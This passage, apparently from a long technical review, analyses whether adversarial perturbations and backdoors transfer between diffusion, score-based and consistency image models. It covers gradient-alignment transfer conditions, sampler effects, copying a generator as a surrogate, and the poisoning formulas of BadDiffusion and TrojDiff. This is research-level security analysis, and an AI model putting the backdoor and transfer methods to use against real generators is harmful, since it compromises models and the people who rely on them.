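| Consistency training | U-Net | VE | One step |
| Progressive distillation | U-Net | VP | One step |

A U-Net is a convolutional network that shrinks the image and then enlarges it. A Transformer cuts the image into patches and processes each patch using information from all the others. Sub-VP is a variant of the VP process with less noise. For the VE models, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the starting noise by the highest noise level so that all the models began from equivalent points.

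Even the least similar pair of models had a reproducibility score of 0.7. A second measure, the fraction of image pairs whose pixels differ by less than 15 out of 255 on average, was never below 0.68. In a wider comparison of twenty settings, which added a distilled consistency model and a second Transformer, every score was above 0.6. Scores were higher between similar networks and between models distilled from similar teachers.

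The model made by consistency training is the most informative. It was trained without a teacher, so its mapping from noise to images can't have come from one, yet it usually produced much the same picture as the others. That is good evidence that models from different families learn the same score. The original NCSN was not among the twenty settings, although several used its VE noise process.

Zhang and colleagues also mapped the dividing lines between starting noises that lead to different images. They took three noises that led to three different kinds of image, generated images from a grid of 10,000 points on the plane through them, and marked which of the three original images each result resembled most. The maps for three models had very similar structures. However, all three models used U-Nets, and the plane passed through ordinary random noises, whereas an attacker would search for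 an unusual direction.

Zhang and colleagues also found agreement on ImageNet, a much more varied set of photographs. They compared three diffusion models with two consistency models, one distilled and one trained without a teacher, and gave every model the same noise and class label. They lowered the similarity threshold to 0.4 because the images were more complex, so the scores aren't comparable with those for CIFAR-10.

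Agreement was weaker for text-to-image models. With a single prompt and the threshold of 0.4, Stable Diffusion 1.3 and 1.4 had an agreement score of 0.63, but the scores among versions 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 were below 0.21. These versions share an image encoder, which affects whether perturbed images transfer between them, and each later version continued the training of an earlier one. The low scores suggest that the CIFAR-10 result may not apply to every large generator.

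In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues generated 50,000 images with a trained model and used them to train a second model with the same architecture. The two models had a reproducibility score of 0.80. They warn that someone could copy a commercial generator this way through its public interface and then run gradient-based attacks on the copy. The copy would be a surrogate whose outputs match the original's unusually well. But they did not try such an attack, and copying a small CIFAR-10 model, as they did, is much easier than copying a commercial text-to-image system.

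### Why diffusion models agree and GANs do not

Zhang and colleagues did not find this agreement between two generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator to fool a classifier, or between two variational autoencoders (VAEs), which train an encoder and decoder together. Models of the same type gave mostly different images for the same random input. The researchers took this as a sign that GANs and VAEs fail to capture the data distribution.

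Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) give a more convincing reason in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*. A GAN or VAE turns Gaussian noise into images, and rotating Gaussian noise doesn't change its distribution. A generator that first rotated the noise would therefore produce the same distribution of images, but a different image from each noise sample. So even two perfect GANs could turn the same noise into completely different images. A diffusion model doesn't have this ambiguity because its training target, the score, is unique.

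Wang and colleagues also explain why agreement survives a change of training images. They trained U-Nets and Transformers on two sets of 30,000 faces with no picture in common, and the models still produced similar faces from the same noise. Much of this agreement follows from two simple statistics that the sets share: the average image $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how pixel values vary together. If a denoiser can use only these statistics, its best estimate of the clean image is

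$$D(x) = \mu + \Sigma(\Sigma + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Along a direction in which the data have variance $\lambda$, the formula multiplies the deviation from the average by $\lambda/(\lambda+\sigma^2)$. At a noise level of 0.5, a direction with variance 1 keeps 80 percent of its deviation, but one with variance 0.01 keeps only 4 percent. The denoiser treats the rest as noise.

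Wang and colleagues used random matrix theory, the study of large matrices with random entries, to calculate how the choice of training images affects this denoiser. On average, having limited data is like having more noise: a larger value $\kappa$ replaces $\sigma^2$ in the formula. The denoiser then removes too much fine detail and pulls images towards the average. Two denoisers trained on different images disagree most along directions whose variance $\lambda$ is close to $\kappa$, because the variance of the estimate is proportional to

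$$\frac{\lambda}{(\lambda+\kappa)^2}$$

At high noise levels these directions describe coarse shapes, and at low noise levels they describe fine detail.

To check that the shared statistics matter, Wang and colleagues split data sets into halves with different averages or variances. Models trained on these halves agreed much less than models trained on ordinary splits. For ordinary splits, the theory partly predicted which starting noises would produce the largest differences between deep networks, with a rank correlation of 0.33 over 1,000 noises. But the differences were much larger than the theory predicted.

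Under the linear formula, models that share $\Sigma$ respond in the same way to a small change in the input, so any attack on the linear part should transfer. But the factor $\lambda/(\lambda+\sigma^2)$ is always below 1, so this part shrinks every perturbation. To change the denoised image by more than the change in the input, an attacker has to exploit the nonlinear part of the network. Some nonlinear behaviour belongs to the ideal score, such as the steep point in the two-number example, where the slope is 4, but other nonlinear behaviour may be specific to one network.

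### The condition for direct transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a condition for direct transfer. Let $\ell(x)$ be the harm to the target model when its input is $x$, and let $\hat\ell(x)$ be the harm to the surrogate. Their gradients with respect to the input are $g$ and $\hat g$. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the harm to the target by approximately

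$$\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x) \approx g^\top\delta$$

The attacker knows only the surrogate's gradient. If the perturbation may have a total length of at most $\epsilon$, the best choice is to spend the whole budget in the surrogate's direction:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{\hat g}{\|\hat g\|_2}$$

Substituting this into the first formula gives the gain on the target:

$$\Delta\ell \approx \epsilon\,\frac{\hat g^\top g}{\|\hat g\|_2} = \epsilon\,\|g\|_2\,\cos\theta$$

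Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The gain is the budget times the length of the target's gradient times $\cos\theta$. An attacker with full access to the target would achieve $\cos\theta = 1$, so $\cos\theta$ is the share of the white-box gain that transfers.

If an image has only two pixels, the surrogate's gradient is $(3,4)$ and the budget is 0.1, the attacker adds $(0.06, 0.08)$. This raises the harm to the surrogate by $0.06\times3+0.08\times4=0.5$. If the target's gradient is $(5,0)$, the harm to the target rises by $0.06\times5=0.3$. Both gradients have length 5 and their cosine is 0.6, so the formula also gives $0.1\times5\times0.6=0.3$. If the target's gradient were $(10,0)$, the harm to the target would rise by 0.6, more than the harm to the surrogate, so a more sensitive target can make up for poor alignment.

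Even a small cosine may be useful in a real image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and two random directions in that many dimensions have a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 0.018. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.1 is therefore more than five times as effective as random noise of the same length, although it transfers only a tenth of the white-box gain.

If each pixel value can change by at most a fixed amount, such as 8/255, the attacker changes every value by that amount and uses the gradient only to choose the sign. The gain on the target then depends on where the surrogate's gradient has the same sign as the target's, with each value weighted by the size of the target's gradient. If the signs match on values with 60 percent of the total weight and differ on the other 40 percent, the attack keeps 20 percent of the white-box gain.

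Demontis and colleagues tested their analysis on classifiers of handwritten digits and Android malware, among others. Attacks transferred better when the surrogate's gradients were better aligned with the target's. Simpler surrogates also tended to work well, since their smoother loss makes it easier to find a perturbation that doesn't depend on chance features of one training set.

The same condition applies to a generative model, but the gradient contains an extra factor. Suppose the harm is half the squared distance between the denoised image $D(x)$ and the correct image $y$. Its gradient is

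$$\nabla_x\,\tfrac12\|D(x)-y\|^2 = J(x)^\top\,(D(x)-y)$$

where the Jacobian $J(x)$ records how strongly each output pixel responds to each input pixel. If two networks produce the same image, the second factor is the same for both. Their Jacobians can still differ, and the reproducibility score does not measure them.

### How models can agree on ordinary inputs and differ under attack

For example, adding $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to a function of one variable changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10. If the target is $f(x)=x$, with a slope of 1 everywhere, the surrogate $x+0.01\sin(1000x)$ has slopes between −9 and 11. An attacker who followed the surrogate's slope to increase the target's output would go the wrong way from about 47 percent of starting points. Training would do little to remove the ripple, because the loss penalises errors in the output, and the ripple adds only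 0.00005 to the mean squared error.

The ripple misdirects the attacker's search, but it cannot stop an effective perturbation from transferring once found. If two models agree to within 0.01 at every input within the budget, a perturbation that moves one output by 1 must move the other by at least 0.98. An effective perturbation can therefore fail to transfer only if the models disagree by a large amount at some input within the budget.

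Tests on typical data reveal little about those places. In the earlier example, the attacker changed each value by up to 0.063, which looks negligible in a single pixel next to noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Over 3,072 values, however, the perturbation has a length of about 3.5. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.5 along any one direction, so the perturbed image lies about seven standard deviations from where the noise would normally put it. Two networks could match on every noisy image in a test set and still have unrelated errors there.

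Noise can help an attacker deal with misleading slopes. Suppose the attacker perturbs the clean image and averages the gradient over many random draws of noise. Let $h$ be the difference between the harm to the two models, and $z$ standard Gaussian noise. Integration by parts gives

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}[h(x+\sigma z)] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}[h(x+\sigma z)\,z]$$

The length of the right-hand side is at most the root-mean-square size of $h$ divided by $\sigma$. If the two models typically differ by 0.01 and the noise level is 0.5, their averaged gradients differ by at most 0.02, however rapidly the individual slopes vary. Agreement on typical noisy images therefore gives an attacker a reliable first step, but the guarantee weakens as the perturbation grows and the inputs become less typical.

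### Agreement drops on inverse problems

Zhang and colleagues found a case in which models that usually agree stop doing so. An inverse problem asks for an image that fits incomplete or damaged measurements. They chose inpainting: they hid a square in the middle of each CIFAR-10 image and had the models fill it in. The method, diffusion posterior sampling, corrects the image after every sampling step. With small changes of notation, the correction is

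$$x_{\text{next}} = x' - \xi\,\nabla_x\,\|y-A(\hat x_0(x))\|_2^2$$

Here $x$ is the current noisy image, $x'$ is the result of an ordinary sampling step, $\hat x_0$ is the network's estimate of the clean image, $y$ is the visible pixels, $A$ is the operation that hides the square, and $\xi$ is the step size. The correction changes the noisy image so that the estimate fits the visible pixels better. Zhang and colleagues removed all randomness from the procedure, so differences in the results came from the networks.

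Agreement was still close among U-Nets and among Transformers, but it fell markedly between the two types. For one test image, the scores across types stayed above 0.5, but for another they dropped below 0.3. Hiding a larger square, 61 percent of the image instead of 25 percent, reduced agreement further. In ordinary generation on the same data set, the seven models had included a Transformer, and the least similar model had scored 0.7.

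Zhang and colleagues offered two conjectures. First, the correction uses the gradient of the score network, which may differ between architectures even when the outputs match. Second, the corrections produce noisy images unlike the training data, and the networks may respond differently to those images. They did not test the two conjectures separately. In an appendix, they argued that inpainting can be reproducible only if both the outputs and the gradients of the networks agree. They inferred from the results that gradients agree between similar architectures.

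An adversarial attack by projected gradient descent uses the network's gradient, as the inpainting correction does, but to produce a bad result. The attacker also looks for inputs on which the network makes unusual errors, so the search tends to lead away from the training data. Agreement between models may well be lower under attack than in inpainting, where the aim is a plausible image.

Attacks can still transfer when agreement drops. Two models can fill a hidden square with different pictures and still have gradients with a cosine of 0.3, which would transfer 30 percent of the white-box gain. The result suggests that a U-Net is the better surrogate for another U-Net. That this holds for both diffusion and consistency models is a guess, since the main inpainting comparison did not include a consistency model.

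Researchers have also measured the Jacobians of trained networks. For the ideal denoiser,

$$J(x) = I+\sigma^2\,\nabla^2\log p(x)$$

where $\nabla^2$ denotes the matrix of second derivatives. This matrix is symmetric, so any asymmetry in a trained network is an error. *Fast constrained sampling in pre-trained diffusion models* (2024) reports clear asymmetry in Stable Diffusion 1.5 for an ImageNet photograph at three noise levels. The error was much smaller on CIFAR-10. *Metropolis-Adjusted Diffusion Models* (2026) measured the antisymmetric part of the score's Jacobian at 16 points per noise level and found that it made up at most 0.66 percent of the sum of squared entries. In terms of length, this is about 8 percent of the Jacobian.

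These figures are only lower bounds on the error, because a symmetric matrix can still be wrong. *Estimating High Order Gradients of the Data Distribution by Denoising* (2021) compared estimated second derivatives with the correct values on three synthetic data sets. Differentiating an ordinary score network gave less accurate results than training a network to predict the second derivatives directly. An accurate score therefore doesn't guarantee equally accurate gradients. None of the three papers measured the cosine between the gradients of two models.

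### Direct transfer between image denoisers

Ordinary image denoisers offer a closer test of direct transfer because they learn almost the same task as a diffusion network at one noise level, which is to recover an image from a copy with added Gaussian noise. In *Evaluating Similitude and Robustness of Deep Image Denoising Models via Adversarial Attack*, Ning, Sun and colleagues (2023) computed perturbations on one denoiser and tested the perturbed images on others. The perturbations changed each pixel by at most 0.012, or about 3/255, and the added Gaussian noise was roughly eight times as large.

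Ning and colleagues measured image quality in decibels, where a loss of 1 decibel means that the squared error rises by about 26 percent. All the denoisers scored about 30 decibels on ordinary noisy images. Perturbations made on DnCNN, a convolutional network trained for one noise level, lowered its score by 0.8 decibels and the scores of three other denoisers by between 0.7 and 0.9. The attack therefore transferred almost completely, although the damage was modest.

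The result was very different when the surrogate was DnCNN-B, a version of the network that isn't told the noise level. The attack lowered DnCNN-B's own output quality by 4.0 decibels and that of a similar denoiser by 2.6. But the denoisers designed for a known noise level lost less than 0.2 decibels, and one improved very slightly. Evidently, small changes to the input in certain directions greatly change DnCNN-B's output but not that of these other networks. Tests on ordinary images did not reveal this difference, because DnCNN-B performed equally well on them.

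Diffusion networks usually receive the noise level as an input, so they resemble the group between which attacks transferred well. Ning, Sun and colleagues (2024) later found in *Adversarial Transferability in Deep Denoising Models* that perturbations made on DnCNN also reduced the quality of a Transformer's output, from 30.4 to 29.4 decibels on average. This is more encouraging for an attacker than the inpainting result, although these networks process the image only once. Neither paper tested a diffusion or consistency model.

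The later paper also trained one DnCNN on animals and another on landscapes, and perturbations still transferred between them. Ning and colleagues therefore attribute transfer to the Gaussian noise used to train all these models. In a space with thousands of dimensions, such noise nearly always has almost the same length. A perturbation parallel to the noise changes that length, which makes the image unlike anything in the networks' training data. However, in a control in the 2023 paper, DnCNN handled ordinary Gaussian noise of the same strength as the perturbed noise well, so length alone cannot explain the damage. If the shared training noise is still part of the reason, some attacks should transfer even between generative models trained on different pictures, whose ideal scores differ.

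## Why attacks might not transfer when objectives and samplers differ

An attack depends on both the trained network and its sampler, and the shared equation determines neither. The attacker computes gradients through one sampler and one network, whose errors depend partly on its training objective. If the target uses a different network or sampler, the perturbation may point in the wrong direction. Some researchers go further and claim that consistency models need their own procedure for planting backdoors.

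Changing the sampler can weaken an attack even when the score is exact. In the earlier example with the data 1 and −1, raising a noisy value from −0.05 to 0.05 at a noise level of 0.5 always switches the output of the probability flow ODE from −1 to 1. The reverse SDE is random and goes from a noisy value $x$ to 1 with probability $\tfrac12(1+\tanh 4x)$. The attack raises this probability from 40 to 60 percent, so it changes the outcome in only about one run in five.

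### A Gaussian example

The effect of each sampler on a perturbation is easiest to calculate when the data are single numbers from a Gaussian distribution with average 0 and standard deviation $s$. At noise level $t$, the noisy values have variance $s^2+t^2$, and the score is $-x/(s^2+t^2)$. The probability flow ODE becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -t\,\nabla_x\log p_t(x) = \frac{t\,x}{s^2+t^2}$$

Its solutions are proportional to $\sqrt{s^2+t^2}$. Following one from noise level $t$ down to zero gives

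$$x_0 = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+t^2}}\;x_t$$

Since this is multiplication, the ODE scales a perturbation of $x_t$ by the same factor. An ideal consistency model maps $x_t$ directly to the end of the same trajectory, so it also scales the perturbation by this factor. For $s=0.5$ and $t=1$, the factor is $0.5/\sqrt{1.25}\approx 0.447$.

The reverse SDE gives the score twice the weight and adds fresh noise with an average of zero. The average $m$ of its values therefore follows

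$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \frac{2t\,m}{s^2+t^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m_0 = \frac{s^2}{s^2+t^2}\;m_t$$

This factor is 0.2, the square of the previous one. In *Diffusion models for Gaussian distributions*, Pierret and Galerne (2024) solve both equations exactly for Gaussian data of any dimension. Converting their solutions from DDPM's scale gives these two factors.

A consistency model can also take two steps. It maps the noisy value to a clean one, adds fresh noise at level 0.5 and maps the result to a clean value. The first step multiplies the perturbation by 0.447 and the second by $0.5/\sqrt{0.5}\approx 0.707$, for a total factor of 0.316. The table compares these samplers with coarse ODE samplers that take one or two straight steps. The last column gives the standard deviation of the outputs, which should be 0.5.

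| Sampler | Factor on the perturbation | Spread of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Probability flow ODE, very small steps | 0.447 | 0.5 |
| Consistency model, one step | 0.447 | 0.5 |
| Consistency model, two steps | 0.316 | 0.5 |
| Consistency model, four steps (noise 0.5 each time) | 0.158 | 0.5 |
| Reverse SDE, very small steps | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Probability flow ODE, one coarse step | 0.2 | 0.224 |
| Probability flow ODE, two coarse steps | 0.3 | 0.335 |

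An ideal consistency model reacts to a perturbation exactly as the many-step ODE does, so generating in one step does not by itself make it more fragile. A coarse ODE sampler reduces the effect of the perturbation, but only because it shrinks all differences between inputs, which also makes its outputs vary too little.

The random samplers shrink the perturbation while keeping the right spread. Each time they add noise, they also pull the value harder towards the data. The new noise replaces the spread that this pull removes, but it doesn't depend on the perturbation. In the example, a perturbation of 0.1 moves the reverse SDE's average output by 0.02, while the fresh noise scatters individual outputs with a standard deviation of 0.45. An attacker who knows the random numbers can ignore the scatter, but the shift is still only 0.02. The influence of the original value shrinks at the same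 rate as the perturbation, which matters when the sampler is supposed to preserve a picture.

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one that proposed DiffPure, prove a more general result in *The Blessing of Randomness*. They start a sampler from two different distributions and compare the outputs by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily one can tell two distributions apart. With an exact score, the ODE leaves the divergence unchanged, and the reverse SDE reduces it. In the Gaussian example, shifting every noisy value by 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.004, which the ODE preserves and the reverse SDE cuts to 0.0008. The ODE preserves it because it shrinks the shift and the natural spread of the values by the same factor.

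How much randomness helps against an attack depends on the data. In the example with 1 and −1, two-step consistency sampling barely helps. After the attack, the first step outputs 1. Noise at level 0.5 then moves the value below zero only 2 percent of the time, so the second step nearly always returns 1. To undo the switch, the fresh noise would have to be comparable to the distance between the alternatives.

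### When the sampler changes the best direction

When the data is a single number, an attacker can only raise or lower it, so the sampler changes the size of the effect but not which direction to choose. An image can be perturbed in many directions. Suppose the data has a standard deviation of 0.5 in a direction that describes coarse shape and 0.05 in one that describes fine detail. At noise level 1, the ODE multiplies perturbations in these directions by 0.447 and 0.050, while the reverse SDE, which samples randomly, multiplies them by 0.2 and 0.0025. The SDE therefore preserves less than half as much of a coarse perturbation as the ODE, but only a twentieth as much of a fine one.

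If the harm is ten times as sensitive to fine detail in the output as to coarse shape, the gradient at the input is (0.447, 0.50) through the ODE and (0.2, 0.025) through the reverse SDE. The cosine of the angle between these gradients is 0.75, so by the condition for direct transfer, a perturbation computed through the ODE achieves three quarters of the white-box gain against the reverse SDE. Both samplers use the same network, and its score is exact, so the entire shortfall is due to the difference between the samplers.

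### Steep places in real data

The Gaussian example has a single peak, whereas a set of images has many clusters. For any data, the ODE can be written with the ideal denoiser $D$ as $dx/dt = (x-D(x))/t$. A very small perturbation $\xi$ of the noisy image then follows

$$\frac{d\xi}{dt} = \frac{(I-J)\,\xi}{t}$$

where $J$ is the denoiser's Jacobian. As the noise level falls, the perturbation shrinks in directions where the slope of the denoiser is below 1 and grows where the slope is above 1. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) derives the corresponding split for other noise schedules: a uniform shrinking plus an amplification that favours directions in which the data vary.

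In the Gaussian example, the denoiser's slope is always below 1. When the data are the two points 1 and −1, its slope at zero is $1/t^2$, which exceeds 1 when the noise level $t$ is below 1. A tiny perturbation at zero grows 21-fold just between noise levels 0.5 and 0.3. *The Information Dynamics of Generative Diffusion* (2025) links this kind of exponential growth to the moments when a trajectory settles into one of several alternatives.

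Many-step samplers can build up such a steep response gradually. A one-step model has to produce all of it in a single pass, so the network itself must be steep. The greatest slope of a function is called its Lipschitz constant. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, prove a lower bound on it for any deterministic function that turns standard Gaussian noise into two equally likely Gaussian clusters. If each cluster has standard deviation $\sigma$ and their centres are a distance $r$ apart,

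$$\text{greatest slope} \;\ge\; \sigma\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r^2}{8\sigma^2}\right)$$

For centres at −1 and 1, the bound is 3.7 when $\sigma=0.5$ and 745 when $\sigma=0.25$. Consistency models usually start from noise about 80 times as large as standard noise, so 745 corresponds to a slope of about 9 on their scale.

The bound applies to both the full ODE sampler and a one-step network, so it gives no reason to think that an ideal one-step model is steeper overall. Salmona and colleagues found that score networks could generate well-separated clusters while keeping their own slopes relatively small. A one-step network, however, has to learn the jump between clusters itself. If it isn't steep enough, the jump becomes a ramp, and inputs on the ramp produce something between the two clusters. An attacker would target this ramp, and its position and steepness depend on training.

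### Measured slopes

Spagnoletti, Haji-Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Iterating Consistency Models*, provide both theory and measurements for consistency models. Their theory generalises the Gaussian example. If the data have a single peak that is at least as sharply curved everywhere as a Gaussian with variance $1/m$, the slope of the exact consistency function at noise level $t$ is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+m\,t^2}}$$

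which equals the factor $s/\sqrt{s^2+t^2}$ when $m=1/s^2$. The function therefore shrinks every perturbation. If the data depart strongly enough from a single peak, the theory guarantees shrinking only at high noise levels.

They then measured two trained latent consistency models, one distilled from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and one trained on faces. For the first, they drew 512 noisy arrays at each of 50 noise levels and took 8,000 random pairs. They divided the distance between each pair's outputs by the distance between its inputs, and extrapolated from the largest ratios to estimate the slope. The estimates were below 1 and followed the theoretical curve with $m\approx0.8$, which falls from 0.99 at the lowest noise level tested to 0.08 at the highest.

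Random pairs are a poor way to find the worst case. The arrays have 16,384 values, so the difference between two random inputs has only a tiny component in any particular direction. Suppose a model multiplied perturbations by 10 in one direction and by 0.7 in every other. The estimate would be about 0.74, but an attacker following the gradient would easily find the steep direction. Pairs far apart can also miss a narrow steep region. The measurement, which leaves out the image encoder, shows that these consistency models are stable under ordinary variation, but it is weak evidence about adversarial perturbations.

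*Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) reports an adversarial search, using projected gradient ascent, for the steepest places in a flow-matching network trained to trace lines. The steepness estimates levelled off around 400, with a maximum of 580. These numbers aren't comparable with those for the consistency models, because the task was different, the search perturbed both the noisy state and the conditioning input, and it measured the largest change in any single value rather than the overall distance. They do show that a trained network in this family can have very steep places.

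*Fractals made Practical* (2026) measured slopes for a DDPM trained on CIFAR-10 with a 50-step DDIM sampler. The greatest slope of a single step was about 1.00 at high noise and up to 1.14 at medium noise, and the cumulative slope was between 50 and 90. The cumulative slope applies to a perturbation of the starting noise on DDPM's scale. If the attacker instead perturbs the photograph before the noise is added, less than 1 percent of the perturbation is left at the highest noise level, so the cumulative slope corresponds to an overall factor of about 0.4 to 0.7. Slopes from different papers are comparable only after such a conversion.

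Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026), in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, found that pretrained denoisers with better image quality tended to have larger Jacobian eigenvalues, meaning that they respond more strongly to input changes in some directions. Because attacks do more harm to a more responsive model, those made on a model with lower image quality could harm a better one more than the reverse.

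### Errors that build up

A real sampler also adds the network's own errors. *Improved Diffusion-Based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) analyses a mismatch between training and sampling. A diffusion network trains on real images with added noise, but during sampling it receives its own previous output, which is already slightly wrong. The paper's bound on the total error grows with every step. If a perturbation makes the first input unusual, each later input may be still further from the training data. A one-step model avoids this accumulation but has no later steps in which to correct a mistake.

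In consistency distillation, the numerical solver doesn't place its point exactly on the diffusion network's trajectory. A consistency model distilled from that network can therefore make different errors from a sampler that runs the network directly.

The effect of network errors also depends on the sampler. Pierret and Galerne trained a DDPM network on a Gaussian texture, for which they knew the correct distribution, and compared a random sampler with a deterministic one at 1,000 steps. The table gives the distance between the generated and correct distributions, so lower is better.

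| Sampler | Exact score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| Random (Euler–Maruyama) | 5.16 | 15.6 |
| Deterministic (Heun) | 3.73 | 56.7 |

The deterministic sampler did better than the random one with the exact score but much worse with the learned score. Pierret and Galerne suggest that fresh noise at every step mitigates earlier errors. If so, an attack that exploits a network's errors should lose more of its strength under a random sampler than the Gaussian example predicts. However, the experiment used only one texture and one network, and it did not test an attack.

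Extra steps also add error in a multistep consistency sampler. Spagnoletti and colleagues show that if the distance from the correct distribution is at most $b$ before a step with factor $q$ and error $E$, it is at most $qb+E$ afterward. In the Gaussian example, where $q=0.707$ at noise level 0.5, repeating the step keeps shrinking the perturbation, but the network's own errors prevent this bound from falling below about $3.4E$.

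### What the training objective changes

Models trained with different objectives can make different errors even when the objectives have the same ideal solution. *On the Stability and Convergence of Flow Map Training* (2026) trained small networks of the same design to learn simple flows in 64 dimensions, using either the MeanFlow or the Lagrangian objective. The flows moved points apart at a rate $\lambda$ between 0.25 and 4. The MeanFlow objective gave a smaller error at every rate, and the Lagrangian objective failed completely above $\lambda=3.5$, where the flow multiplies distances by more than 33. Small perturbations do the most damage where trajectories separate quickly, so this result casts doubt on the idea that models with shared equations behave alike under attack.

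*Cumulative Marginal Matching for One-Step Diffusion* (Regmi and Li, 2026) points out that most objectives for fast generators penalise errors at separate points of a trajectory and ignore how one error affects later steps. It proposes an objective that penalises the accumulated error instead. A few-step model trained this way might respond to a perturbation differently from one trained with the usual losses, even if both come from the same base model.

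Distillation doesn't remove the problem, because real students don't follow their teacher's trajectories exactly. In *Inconsistencies In Consistency Models*, Vouitsis, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2024) distilled two students from SDXL, a large latent diffusion model. They trained one with the normal consistency loss and the other to match the endpoint of the teacher's ODE solver directly. With the DDIM solver, the average endpoint error was 0.29 for the normal student and 0.25 for the direct one, but the normal student made much better images, with a one-step FID of 103.9 against 158.6. The same pattern held for other solvers and settings. Good image quality is therefore no evidence that a student has copied its teacher's trajectories, and an attack that relies on those trajectories may fail on the student.

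### Gradients that are hard to obtain

An attack can also fail because the attacker can't find the perturbation. Gradients through many-step samplers take a lot of computation, as PhotoGuard's diffusion attack showed. *Consistency Model is an Effective Posterior Sample Approximation for Diffusion Inverse Solvers* (2024) reduces the computation by replacing the ODE with a consistency model. Optimising through the consistency model often produced images that satisfied a recognition network but not a human observer. The paper describes these images as adversarial examples and proposes adding a little noise to the consistency model's output to prevent them. They fooled the recognition network rather than the consistency model, but they show how usable a one-step gradient is.

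Randomness also makes the search harder because the gradient of a single run can be misleading. If the data are just 1 and −1, every run of the reverse SDE ends at one of those two numbers. A tiny change to the input leaves the result of nearly every run unchanged, so the gradient of a single run is almost always zero. Yet the average output at noise level 0.5 has a slope of 4 at an input of zero. That slope comes entirely from the rare runs in which a tiny change switches the result, and an attacker who averages over a few runs will probably miss them. Image models give smoother outputs, so the effect should be milder, but gradients may still vary a great deal between runs.

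When an attack on a many-step random sampler fails, the model may be robust to the perturbation, or the attacker's search may have missed a perturbation that works. In the second case, attacks might transfer from a consistency model, which could be a useful surrogate because it computes nearly the same mapping and its gradients take little compute.

### Where the two views part

The shared-score view is consistent with some differences between samplers, since the factors in the Gaussian example follow from the ideal score. The disagreement is about differences those factors don't explain.

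| Change | If the shared score decides | If objective and sampler decide |
|---|---|---|
| Different sampler, same weights | Attack weakens by roughly the ideal factor | Attack weakens more, and its best direction changes |
| Different family, same kind of sampler | Little loss | Large loss |
| Distilled student | Attack transfers, as it does to a model trained without a teacher | Attack transfers only as far as the student copies the teacher's errors |
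| Randomness removed from both models | Differences between families mostly disappear | Each model becomes easier to attack, but transfer stays poor |

To test the role of the sampler, a researcher could compute a perturbation on a DDPM with the probability flow ODE, then reuse it on the same DDPM with a random sampler and on an NCSN-type model of the same data with the ODE. If the shared-score view is right, the perturbation should work nearly as well on the NCSN-type model as in the original attack. If it fails there but works on the DDPM with the random sampler, the differences between networks matter more than the sampler.

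To study the effect of distillation, the attack can be tested on two consistency models of the same data, one distilled from the attacked diffusion model and one trained without a teacher. Success on the student alone fits both views, because a student can inherit its teacher's faults as well as its score. *Robust One-step Speech Enhancement via Consistency Distillation* (2025) treats it as inevitable that a strictly trained student inherits the teacher's errors and biases, and adds random noise during distillation so that the student matches the teacher less closely. Success on the independently trained model would be strong evidence for a shared weakness. Among students, transfer should depend on how closely they follow the teacher's ODE, so the direct student of Vouitsis and colleagues should be easier to attack, despite its worse images.

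The third test needs the most care because fixing the random numbers or switching to a deterministic sampler makes the attacker's search easier. Switching samplers also lets more of the perturbation through. If the researcher computes a new attack after removing the randomness, both views predict a higher success rate. The test can show whether the networks share the weakness only if the researcher computes a perturbation against one family's deterministic sampler and applies it unchanged to another's.

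## Whether backdoor attacks carry over

Researchers have used closely related methods to plant backdoors in DDPMs, score-based models and consistency models, so the attack method transfers, though not equally well to all three. A backdoor already in place is more fragile. In published tests, changing the sampler disabled one even though the weights stayed the same.

### Moving the centre of the noise

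The eyeglasses backdoor of Chou, Chen and Ho is known as BadDiffusion. Its poisoned training examples fade into noise centred on a picture $r$ that contains the trigger, instead of on zero:

$$x'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;y + \left(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\right) r + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;z$$

Here $y$ is the backdoor target, such as the cat, and $z$ is standard Gaussian noise. The picture $r$ is an ordinary training image with the trigger stamped on it. When $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.25, the poisoned example is half cat and half $r$, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.87, and at the noisiest timesteps it contains almost none of the cat.

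To get back to the cat, the sampler has to undo this shift. But the victim runs a standard sampler, which is designed for noise centred on zero, so the correction has to come from the network's noise prediction. The normal forward drift, $-\tfrac12\beta x$, pulls towards zero, while the poisoned drift, $-\tfrac12\beta(x-r)$, pulls towards $r$. The reverse SDE therefore needs an extra $\tfrac12\beta r$. The sampler multiplies the predicted noise by $\beta/\sigma$, where $\sigma=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, so the network provides the right correction if it adds $\tfrac12\sigma r$ to its prediction. For small steps, this matches BadDiffusion's training target, which is $z$ for a normal example and $z+\tfrac12\sigma r$ for a poisoned one.

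Chen, Song and Li published a similar attack, TrojDiff, in 2023. It uses a different shift:

$$x'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;y + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;(\mu + \gamma z)$$

The image $\mu$ is a faded copy of the trigger, and the factor $\gamma < 1$ weakens the noise to make room for it. The trigger therefore grows in proportion to the noise. TrojDiff corrects for the shift by changing both the training and the sampler, so the attacker must control the program that generates the images, whereas BadDiffusion only requires the victim to download the weights.

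### One parameter for the sampler's randomness

Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, extended their method to score-based models and to deterministic samplers. They write the poisoned example as

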